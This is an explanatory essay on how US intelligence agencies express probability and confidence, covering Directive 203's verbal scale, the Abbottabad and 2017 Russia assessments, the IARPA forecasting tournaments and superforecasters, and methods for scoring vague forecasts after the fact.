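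Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, writes in *Writing Intelligible Intelligence* (2019) that the council often used a footnote to state that it had medium confidence in a paper's assessments unless it said otherwise. He calls this a "hand wave" that covered the lack of any method for thinking about confidence, and suggests that a harsher critic would call it self-protection. He believes the reforms after Iraq made analysts more risk-averse, but this is only his impression, and he had seen extreme hedging well before them. In the mid-1990s, after the votes in a foreign election were in, he read an analysis of it and still could not tell whether the analysis had been right.

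Treverton banned "we assess" and "probably" from *Global Trends*, the council's public report on the long-term future. He told the drafters to write "will" for anything they thought likely and "won't" for anything they thought unlikely, so that if they were wrong they would be "visibly wrong". The drafters did not follow all of these instructions. The rule would make errors easier to see, but it would erase the difference between a 55 percent forecast and a 95 percent one, which policymakers often need to know.

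Jackisch (2026) makes a more promising proposal in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a preprint from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service. The analyst starts from the base rate and moves further toward their own estimate the more confident they are in it. If coups follow 10 percent of comparable crises and an analyst who has studied this one thinks the probability is 60 percent, full confidence would give 60, no confidence would give 10, and halfway confidence would give 35 if the adjustment is proportional. The policymaker then gets one probability and doesn't have to work out how a separate confidence rating should change it.

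### Was bin Laden in the compound?

By the spring of 2011, the CIA had traced one of Osama bin Laden's couriers to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that bin Laden was living there. This time the president received numerical probabilities. The journalist Mark Bowden, who interviewed Barack Obama and several of his advisers, reported that the leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95 percent and that most others put it at about 80. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60. Some of those asked to look for weaknesses in the case said 40 or even 30.

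When Obama asked why the figures differed so much, Morell answered that everyone had the same information, but people who had recently succeeded against al-Qaeda tended to be surer than those who had lived through the Iraq failure. Obama decided to treat the question as a coin toss and ordered the raid anyway. He later complained that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information.

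His complaint is understandable, but with numbers, Obama could ask about the spread in his advisers' odds before he decided. The 1951 Yugoslavia estimate used words, and Kent learned how far apart his colleagues' odds were only after it had gone out. Calling the odds a coin toss is harder to defend, because the simple average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 is about 69 percent, and Obama lost some of what his advisers had told him by rounding it to 50. But if he would have sent the helicopters at 50 percent, the difference did not matter to his decision.

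Bin Laden was there, and American special forces killed him. The team leader's forecast has a Brier score of almost zero and a 40 percent forecast has a score of 0.36, but a single event can't show who had judged the evidence better. As Friedman and Zeckhauser note, there was a correct answer to where he was hiding all along, and analysts were still uncertain of it when Obama authorised the raid.

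### High or moderate confidence about Putin

On 6 January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published an assessment that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the American presidential election. The most disputed finding was that Putin and his government "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances when possible. All three agencies agreed with this finding, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence, but they did not say how likely it was to be true.

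In July 2025 John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, released a review in which the agency's own analysts re-examined the assessment. They concluded that the "aspired" finding had relied too heavily on one secret report to justify high confidence, and that the NSA's moderate confidence had been right, but they did not dispute that Russia had interfered. They also criticised the rushed schedule and the unusual involvement of the agencies' heads. John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2016, had supported including material from the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump, over the objections of senior CIA officers. Later that month Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released a harsher report by Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee and accused Obama's officials of manufacturing the finding.

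Brennan and Clapper rejected this, saying that the dossier, which the agencies had summarised in an annex, was not a basis for the assessment's conclusions. They could also cite the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had examined the assessment under a Republican chairman and published its findings in 2020. Members from both parties found that the assessment was well supported, that analysts had faced no political pressure to reach particular conclusions, and that the agencies had justified their different confidence levels and presented them properly.

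The charge of manufacturing a conclusion is much more serious than the CIA review's own criticism of this finding, which concerns a difference of one level on a three-level confidence scale. Even that difference is hard to settle, because Directive 203 allows analysts to base confidence on the quantity and quality of their sources, their logic and their understanding of the topic, but gives no rule for weighing them. Reliance on one report is a strong objection if confidence depends mainly on sources, but a weaker one if analysts may also reason from Russia's public behaviour, such as its state media's favourable coverage of Trump, which the 2017 assessment cited.

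The agencies would have made the disagreement clearer by stating probabilities. If the CIA had written 95 percent and the NSA 80, readers would have known that both thought the finding very likely. The numbers would not have ended the dispute, because people may never agree on what Putin wanted and so may never be able to score the estimates. Stating probabilities also would not have resolved the complaints about the dossier and the schedule.

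### Seven bands or four

A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that seven bands are too many and that four would be easier to use. The writer recalls debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. Kent had earlier cut his own list from eleven expressions to five for a similar reason.

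But the article is wrong that analysts must choose within increments of five percentage points. Only the two end bands are about that narrow. The middle one covers ten points, and the other four cover 15 or 25. Tournament evidence also counts against having only four bands, because sorting forecasts into seven already loses some accuracy and wider bands would generally lose more. Still, a band nobody uses carries no information, so the case for four bands depends partly on whether analysts avoid the present scale.

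The choice of words matters at least as much as the number of bands. One of the four proposed terms is apparently "possible", meaning 30 to 50 percent, which ChatGPT gave as its answer when the writer asked about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. Words like "possible" are among those that readers interpret most differently, so a simpler scale that made the term official could easily confuse more readers than the scale it replaced.

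The former analyst also writes that only "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the directive's framework. The article gives no count, and the claim depends on what counts as using the framework. As evidence, the former analyst says that analysts prefer words such as "likely" and "unlikely" to percentages. But both words are among the directive's terms, and it requires analysts to use those terms, not percentages. An analyst who writes "likely" while believing the chance is 70 percent has complied fully, perhaps without ever looking at the directive's table.

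Older evidence makes it plausible that analysts neglect any formal scale. Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found that only 16 expressed probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even". In another 70, the analysts discussed several outcomes without indicating, even in words, how probable any was. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined key judgments from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that "will" was by far the most common of 50 expressions, with more than 700 uses. But both studies cover estimates written before the seven bands existed. For the years since, Treverton reports that every product of the National Intelligence Council came with a key translating its words into percentages. That is hard to reconcile with "a tiny percentage" for that office, though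 it produces only a small share of American intelligence analysis. Treverton also doubts that any policymaker ever looked at the key.

### The rules in late 2026

Directive 203 is still in force. A July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists the January 2015 version and no successor. Amendments since then have strengthened the role of the ombudsman who hears complaints about political pressure and required annual training in the standards, but they have kept the seven bands and the ban on mixing likelihood with confidence. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* treats the directive as the text to change, as do others who want to change the standards.

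The offices that apply it are less stable. DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026) reported that the acting director of national intelligence removed about 50 staff within days in June 2026. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported in November that the CIA was reluctant to lend analysts to the National Intelligence Council, whose estimates depend on them.

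The government has meanwhile enforced the standards in a way that has little to do with probability. In February the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 products that fell short of the standards to be retracted or substantially revised. The president's intelligence advisory board had picked these out from hundreds, and the agency's stated complaint was political bias. Analysts who read the announcement learn that a paper can be withdrawn years later for its slant, but they have no comparable reason to worry that someone will check how often the things they called "likely" came true.

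## Forecasting tournaments that required numbers, 2010 to 2015

Directive 203 does not require anyone to score analysts' forecasts, but the intelligence agencies have paid researchers to score outsiders' forecasts. Their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), sponsored a forecasting tournament that ran from September 2011 to 2015, in four seasons of about nine months each. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran from the University of Pennsylvania, won every season.

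Tetlock had promised anonymity to the experts in his earlier study, so none of them could publicly win or lose, but forecasters in the new project could see how they ranked. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required them to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first season began with 2,246 people, and those who answered enough questions received $150 regardless of their accuracy.

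### From a vague sentence to a question

Suppose a columnist had written in September 2011 that tension in the seas off China "could well turn deadly before long". That month, IARPA released a question on whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by 31 December. The question replaced "before long" with a date, "the seas off China" with two named seas, and "turn deadly" with at least one civilian death. Each forecaster had to replace "could well" with a percentage.

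Forecasters could now look up how often such events happen. The project's best performers started at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimate as weeks passed without the event. Nobody could have done this with the columnist's sentence, because it gave no deadline and a base rate requires a time period.

On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass after the coast guard caught him fishing illegally. This counted as a lethal confrontation. The project's trained teams did very badly on the question, scoring about the same as a constant forecast of 15 percent would have. Untrained people working alone did slightly better.

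The columnist had presumably been worried about warships. A stabbing on a fishing boat would not have justified that worry, but it was enough to resolve the forecasting question. Under the question's literal wording, a naval battle that killed only sailors would not have counted.

Question writers can reduce this problem by listing the ways an event might happen. Another question from the first season asked whether the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office" before 1 January 2012. He resigned in November. Because the question ended with a catch-all, nobody had to decide whether he left voluntarily or was forced out. But it did not cover who would govern Italy next, which many readers wanted to know.

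IARPA chose questions that mattered to foreign policy and did not try to make them suitable for statistical models. Its main restriction was that a judge had to be able to record the outcome. All the questions concerned the future, so the tournament did not test judgments about the present, such as whether a government is secretly building a weapon. Analysts spend much of their time on such judgments.

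### Entering a number and changing it

Forecasters entered a probability from 0 to 100 percent on a website and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, though one lasted two days and another more than a year.

The project calculated a Brier score for each day and averaged the daily scores, which rewarded people for being right early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens at the end. A forecaster who says 20 percent for 60 days and then 90 percent scores 0.39. If she moves to 90 percent after 30 days, her score improves to 0.20.

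Most people rarely updated their forecasts. In the second season, ordinary forecasters entered only about one and a half predictions per question, while the superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers from the season before, entered 7.8. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a book chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), calls frequent updating the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. The harm from not updating was clearest among people who declared themselves certain. Forecasts of 100 percent were right only about 70 percent of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, compared with about 90 percent in the last fifth.

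Averaging scores over days could also reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. The Brier score is strictly proper for a single forecast, but a question about whether something will happen by a date closes early if it happens. Suppose a forecaster on a ten-day question sees a 20 percent chance that the event will happen on the first day, and no chance after that. Her first forecast is her whole score if the event happens, but only a tenth of her score if it doesn't, and she can then enter zero for the other nine days. She gets the best expected score by saying 71 percent on the first day, although she believes 20.

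Real questions are seldom so lopsided, so the distortion was probably much smaller in practice. But the research consultancy Arb (2022) notes in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that the rule could have encouraged the project's forecasters to overstate the chance of such events. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a later public forecasting site, is not proper either.

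Forecasters got feedback from leaderboards, which showed them their own Brier scores and those of the top 10% of their experimental group. Team members also saw how their team compared with others.

### Training and teams

The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions to test what made them more accurate. Some received about 45 minutes of online training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others joined teams whose members could share news and criticise one another's reasoning.

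The table below gives average Brier scores in the second season for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used the scale from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
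| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did only a little better than someone who always forecasts 50 percent, which scores 0.25 on any yes-or-no question. Everyone improved as the deadline approached and news came in. The superforecasters were slightly more accurate in the first week than the untrained people working alone were in the last.

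Training seems to have a modest but durable benefit. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four seasons. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, a study of three seasons, found that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and by 1 point when they had both training and a team. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* examined messages within teams and found that those who reasoned explicitly in probabilities did better, although better forecasters may just be more likely to write that way.

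Hauenstein and colleagues dispute these results in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025). Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when. A forecaster who picked easy questions, or waited until the outcome was nearly clear, would earn a good score without being a better judge of world politics. When Hauenstein and colleagues controlled for these choices, the effects of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed.

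Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replied that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are skills that accurate forecasters need. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find people who know the limits of their knowledge, but it is less convincing for an intelligence agency, which can't decline to answer when a president asks about a coup. The researchers had already partly addressed the objection in the original analysis, where the benefits of training and teams remained after they controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of updates. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with the critics, which should settle most of the disagreement because everyone would answer the same questions in the same period.

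### Pooling the forecasts

IARPA judged each team on its combined forecast, not on its members' individual forecasts. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or had worked hard. It then averaged the forecasts as log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not) and pushed the result towards 0 or 100 percent.

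The last step, moving the combined forecast further from 50 percent, makes sense when forecasters rely on different evidence. Suppose three people each put the chance of a ceasefire at 70 percent, one because of troop movements, another because of a speech and the third because of an empty treasury. Someone who knew all three facts would be more confident than any of them. A 70 percent chance is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Squaring those odds would give 5.44, or about 84 percent. But if all three had read the same newspaper article, 70 percent would have been the better answer. The project therefore used earlier results to estimate how far to move the forecast.

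Tetlock and colleagues credit these statistical methods with a 35 percent improvement over simple averaging, compared with about 10 percent each for recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets. The best pooled forecasts were 60 percent more accurate than the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone, and 40 percent more accurate than those of the rival research teams. They were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts.

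That last figure, 86 percent, is the share of daily forecasts that were on the right side of 50 percent, not the share of events the project predicted correctly. A question that stayed open for 200 days contributed 200 daily forecasts, many of them made when the answer was already fairly obvious. The figure also doesn't measure confidence, since a correct forecast made at 51 percent counts as much as one made at 99 percent. The comparisons with other forecasters are better evidence because everyone faced the same questions.

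The project's biggest surprise was the superforecasters, 60 top performers whom it placed in five teams of 12 after the first season. Some experts whom the researchers consulted expected them to fall back towards the average, as lucky winners do, but they improved. Luck does not easily explain their later success, but that success does not show how well they would have done without special treatment. They now had talented teammates and a flattering title, and they answered an average of 95 questions each, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet tested the effect of the title alone.

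*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared groups in the fourth season and found that small crowds of elite forecasters beat ordinary crowds three times their size. The advantage held both when people stated probabilities directly and when they traded in a prediction market, where prices serve as forecasts.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent?

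No published data directly compare superforecasters with intelligence analysts who had access to secrets, although people often repeat that the superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported, citing a participant in the project, that the "top forecasters" had done about 30 percent better than the average analyst. He did not explain where the figure came from.

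For Ignatius's figure, people usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of a classified prediction market for analysts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best pooling method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, explain that this method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary participants. They add that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he can hardly have taken his figure from the finished study.

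Much of the gap seems to have come from how the forecasts were pooled. According to Arb, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of its forecasters did notably worse. Goldstein's team also picked the best method after seeing the results, which tends to overstate how well the chosen method performs, although they replied that several other methods came within 2 percent of it.

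The analysts in the market may not have represented their profession either. Mandel (2019) points out in his commentary *Too soon to tell...* that they were a small group of volunteers, who may have been better than their colleagues at making numerical forecasts. On the other hand, some may have been guessing casually about subjects outside their expertise, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

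Some indirect evidence supports the popular version, in which superforecasters beat the intelligence analysts. In the fourth season, the superforecasters had their own prediction market, which was not significantly more or less accurate than the pooling method that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. The superforecasters might therefore have beaten the analysts' market by a similar margin. But nobody compared the two markets directly, and combining results from different seasons is a weak substitute.

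The project's researchers helped to spread the error. In a 2017 article, some of them wrote that Goldstein's study had found that superforecasters outperformed analysts by roughly 30 percent. The 2019 chapter credits "intelligent lay people", and Atanasov and colleagues credit elite forecasters. In fact, a sophisticated method of combining many outsiders' forecasts beat one market of volunteer analysts by about 35 percent. This is still impressive, since the outsiders had no classified information.

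### What a word costs

Researchers could also use the tournament to test the poets' complaint that numbers give judgments about world affairs a false precision. If the complaint is right, replacing a forecaster's 70 percent with a rough category should not reduce accuracy, and might even improve it by tempering overconfident forecasts.

Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the probability scale into bands and moved every forecast to the middle of its band. A forecast of 90 percent becomes 75 percent with two bands, 83 percent with three, and 87.5 percent on the official American scale, where it counts as "very likely". If the event happens, the Brier score worsens from 0.010 to 0.063, 0.028 or 0.016, respectively. If it does not happen, rounding improves the score, because the rounded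 forecast gave the event a lower probability. Rounding therefore worsens scores on average only if the original numbers contained real information.

The researchers chose the bands to imitate how analysts write. Two bands stand for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three stand for low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. Seven equal bands follow an older scale from the National Intelligence Council, and the last column uses the ranges in Directive 203. The table shows the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score on each question.

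| Group | Original score | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Official seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Alone, no training | 0.189 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Teams, trained | 0.136 | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

Rounding made forecasts less accurate in every group, including people with no training, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This is strong evidence against the view that the extra precision adds no information, but weaker evidence against the official scale, which reduced most people's accuracy very little. A loss of 0.7 percent would change a score of 0.153 to 0.154.

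The figures for superforecasters look more dramatic than they are because the researchers calculated a percentage change for each question and then averaged them, and a tiny score can easily grow by an enormous percentage. A worsening of 562 percent would turn the superforecasters' average score of 0.093 into 0.616. Nobody can score that badly with two bands, since somebody who says 75 percent and is wrong scores only 0.563.

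For example, suppose superforecasters are nearly certain of the right answer to one question and score 0.002. Rounding to two bands raises this to about 0.063, an increase of roughly 3,000 percent. On a second, harder question, rounding raises their score from 0.20 to 0.21, or 5 percent. The two increases average about 1,500 percent, but the average score rises by only about 35 percent. The medians, which questions like the first affect less, are considerably lower. The superforecasters' median loss was 142 percent with two bands, 55 percent with three, 10 percent with seven equal bands and 1.7 percent with the official seven.

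The losses from rounding are real, though. Rounding to three bands turns a 2 percent chance of war into a 17 percent chance, and a government might act very differently on the two. The squared error between them is small, but the Brier score doesn't take into account how much harm a war would do.

(The 2019 chapter prints 10.4 percent where the table above has 40.4. This is probably a misprint, because the original article also reports that superforecasters' most extreme forecasts, which were very common, lost 86 percent on average with seven equal bands.)

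The official scale did better than seven equal bands because its end bands are narrow. A forecast of 98 percent becomes about 97 on the official scale but 93 with equal bands. This matters a good deal because 19 percent of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent. The researchers put these in the end bands because Directive 203 has no terms for certainty.

### When the reader does the rounding

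The loss from the official scale is small if readers take "likely" to mean exactly 67.5 percent, the middle of its range, but few real readers do. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, about two in five best estimates fell outside the official range when people saw only the words.

If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, someone who forecasts 70 percent expects a Brier score of 0.21. Rounding the forecast to 67.5 percent adds the square of the gap, 0.0006, which worsens the score by 0.3 percent. In Kucharski's quiz, readers commonly took "likely" to mean anything up to 85 percent. A reader who acts on 85 percent adds 0.0225 to the score, which worsens it by nearly 11 percent. Misreading a word can therefore reduce accuracy far more than rounding does. The study measured only the rounding, so its 0.7 percent loss applies only when everyone knows the official meaning of each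 word.

Friedman and colleagues could not include readers in their study. They could not score a forecast of "high confidence" directly, because nobody knows whether its author meant 70 or 90 percent. Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, which the researchers later turned into categories. The study therefore can't show whether people who have to use words instead of numbers would think less carefully about the odds.

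Seven bands were also too few for 42 percent of the questions. For each question, the researchers looked for the smallest number of equal bands that did no detectable harm to accuracy, and the average was 6.1. The average superforecaster could use about 11. When people were free to choose any percentage, about half of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another quarter were other multiples of five, which suggests that most people found steps of five or ten points natural.

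The study also bears on Kent's division between poets and mathematicians. Once the researchers controlled for accuracy, education and skill with numbers did not predict who benefited from precision, but training, teamwork and answering more questions did. The result for answering more questions is partly a statistical artefact, because small losses are easier to detect in people who make more forecasts. The findings are encouraging for agencies that want to teach the skill. But the true poets probably did not enter, since participants had volunteered for a contest in which they would have to state hundreds of probabilities. More than half of the participants also had postgraduate training.

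The forecasts were also short-term, made 76 days on average before the question closed. The losses persisted when the researchers separated near forecasts from more distant ones, so they did not come only from easy forecasts in the last few days. But a National Intelligence Estimate may look five years ahead, and Tetlock's earlier experts had struggled to beat simple rules over such periods. The tournament could not test whether the difference between 60 and 70 percent is meaningful that far ahead.

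### When only the winner gets a prize

Proper scoring gives forecasters who want the best possible average score a reason to be honest. But when only the top scorer wins a prize, forecasters can often improve their chances by exaggerating, as Witkowski (2021) explains in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*.

Suppose eleven people compete for a prize for the best forecast of a single event, and all believe it has a 60 percent chance. If they all say 60, they tie, and each can expect an eleventh of the prize. If one of them says 61 instead, she wins the whole prize if the event happens, which is 60 percent likely. Her expected Brier score barely changes, from 0.2400 to 0.2401. The others then have a reason to say 62, and so on. These contestants have little to lose by being too definite, whereas the columnist risked her reputation by being definite.

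A bold forecaster can also win without any strategy. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, imagines 100 events that each have an even chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 50 percent every time and scores exactly 25 points, where lower is better. Someone who says 40 or 60 percent at random expects 26 points but has about a 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. People whose forecasts are further from the true probabilities do worse on average, but their scores also vary more, so among hundreds of contestants some of them will get very lucky.

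Aldous simulated a contest with 300 people and 100 questions of varying difficulty, in which the typical error in people's probabilities ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate forecaster. The most accurate forecasters never won, because they gave nearly identical answers and so could not get lucky separately.

This result depends on the model's assumptions. When even the best contestants made errors of 15 points, which is probably closer to real life, better forecasters were more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that people's errors were independent. In practice, most forecasters read the same news and make the same mistakes, so a weaker forecaster is less likely to win by luck.

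The Good Judgment Project offered no cash prize for coming first, but its leader boards and superforecaster title rewarded a place near the top. Sempere and Lawsen criticize Good Judgment Open for the same incentive, since its top 2 percent can become superforecasters. If many people in the original project had exaggerated their forecasts to win the title, the superforecasters should have looked overconfident the following season. Instead, they were better calibrated than everyone else, so the incentive seems to have done little damage there. It could do more in a short contest with a large prize, where there is no second season to show whether the winner was just lucky.

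Organisers can also change how they choose the winner. Witkowski describes a contest in which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, and the most accurate forecaster has a better chance of winning than anyone else. In a second design, the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows, provided that learning about one event would not change forecasters' beliefs about the others.

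## Scoring vague forecasts after the fact, 2010 to 2019

The tournaments could score only numerical forecasts on questions written for the purpose. Around 2010, Paul Lehner and others at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, tried to score published forecasts with their vague wording intact. Many of the intelligence analysts they spoke to thought this was impossible or undesirable. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) paraphrases their objections. Some asked how anyone could judge the accuracy of a forecast that was never definite. Some pointed out that a good warning may lead policymakers to prevent the event, which makes the warning look wrong. Others thought accuracy mattered less than giving officials understanding and options.

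Lehner and his colleagues replied that the harder a forecast is to judge, the more easily its author can misremember it as a success. They accepted that a critical review is the best way to learn why one forecast failed. But a policymaker who asks "why should I trust your estimates next time?" needs to know how often forecast events happened when analysts used the same words before.

### Readers supply the number

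Lehner and colleagues set out the full method in 2012. It has four steps.

1. Researchers list every future event that a document forecasts without a condition, staying close to the original wording. If the document gives no deadline, they choose one.
2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability it implies for each event, whatever they believe themselves. The average is the event's imputed probability.
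3. Other people, who see neither the document nor the readers' numbers, investigate whether each event happened. They may answer that they don't know.
4. The researchers score the imputed probabilities against these verdicts, as they would any other numerical forecasts.

The table below shows four events taken from the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. All were to happen between January 2007 and July 2009. The error is the gap between the average probability and the outcome.

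| Event | Readers | Average | Verdicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk will violently resist what they see as Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | 88% | Yes, don't know | 0.12 |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | No, don't know | 0.83 |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of stability | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | Yes, don't know | 0.17 |
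| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | Yes, no | None |

The sentence about Kirkuk, that Arab groups "continue to resist violently", contained no probability word, but readers took it to mean a chance of about 90 percent.

The estimate never defined "major driver", and in the 2010 paper one of the people judging the outcomes asks what the phrase "really" means. Lehner and colleagues accepted a single person's verdict if nobody contradicted it, so one person's understanding of "major driver" decided whether the forecast about violence had an error of 0.83 or 0.17.

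The item on Turkey has a different problem. The estimate said Turkey was "determined to eliminate" the safe haven, which describes Turkey's intentions, but the researchers turned this into a forecast that Turkey would succeed. That may be why the readers' numbers ranged from 30 to 70 percent.

A vague forecast can be scored if other people supply what its author left out. Here, the researchers supplied the deadline, the readers supplied the likelihood, and the people judging the outcomes decided what the event was.

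### Good calibration and large errors

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to 14 documents: nine forecasts by Stratfor, three documents from the military publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. The documents contained 237 events, and most readers could give a probability for all but one of them. Agreement among the three people who read everything was 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. But some read more cautiously than others, with one reader's probabilities averaging 71 percent and another's 62.

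The people judging outcomes reached a verdict on 187 events, of which 115 had happened. The imputed probabilities had an average absolute error of 0.356. By this measure, the analysts' careful wording added very little, because somebody who ignored every qualifier and treated all 187 events as certain would have been wrong 72 times, for an average error of 0.385. The documents still seem to have been quite informative, since somebody who always said 50 percent would have had an error of 0.50.

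Absolute error is a poor measure, though, because it rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports f, the absolute error she should expect is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

A forecaster who considers an event 75 percent likely can expect an absolute error of 0.375 if she says so and 0.25 if she claims to be certain. Her expected Brier score is lower, and therefore better, if she reports 75 percent (0.19) than if she claims certainty (0.25). Lehner and colleagues used absolute error because it is easy to understand, and said in a footnote that they did not claim it was a proper score.

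They also published figures from which a Brier score can be roughly reconstructed. The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Outcome variance is the Brier score of somebody who always gives the overall share of events that happened as the forecast. Here that share was 61 percent, which scores 0.237. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that did not, and calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the observed frequencies. The documents had a discrimination of 0.066 and a calibration error of 0.018, so their Brier score was about 0.19, only slightly better than 0.237.

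The calibration was good. The probabilities readers assigned differed from how often the events happened by about 11 percentage points on average. For example, of 51 events that readers put at around 90 percent, 41 happened. Lehner and his colleagues had expected analysts to be badly overconfident, and admitted that the results did not support this.

But the forecasts did not separate events that happened from those that did not very well. The average imputed probability was 74 percent for the first group and 52 percent for the second. In the Iraq estimate, the averages were 62 and 58 percent, so a reader would have learned almost nothing about which of its forecasts to believe.

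Lehner and colleagues attribute this largely to what analysts choose to write about. Short papers for senior officials leave out the obvious and usually describe what will probably happen. As a result, 114 of the 187 imputed probabilities were between 70 and 90 percent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only her 75 percent forecasts would also show no discrimination, however much she knew about other events.

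This is a good reason not to blame the authors for poor discrimination, but calibration has a similar limitation. The method scores only events that a document mentions, so an analyst who never mentioned an imminent coup would not get a worse score.

Readers who knew how events had turned out might have assigned higher probabilities to the ones that happened. To check for this, the researchers had people read three of the documents near the start of the forecast period. Those forecasts were no less accurate than the others, which is some evidence that hindsight did not inflate the scores.

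When two people decided the outcome of the same event, they agreed 79 percent of the time. They would agree about that often if each was right 88 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, since 0.88² + 0.12² is 0.79. Correcting for mistakes at this rate barely changed the results. But the correction assumes that each event has a right answer. Two people who disagree about a "major driver" may know the same facts and mean different things by the phrase.

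### Intelligence reports against a classified market

The next study used imputed probabilities to compare intelligence reports with a classified prediction market, the same one earlier compared with the Good Judgment Project. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the market worked. IARPA and an office under the director of national intelligence launched it in 2010 on the agencies' classified network, where it ran until 2020. Analysts bought and sold shares in possible events, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. For example, a share might pay 100 points if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If analysts traded that share at 60 points, the price implied about a 60 percent chance of a test. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

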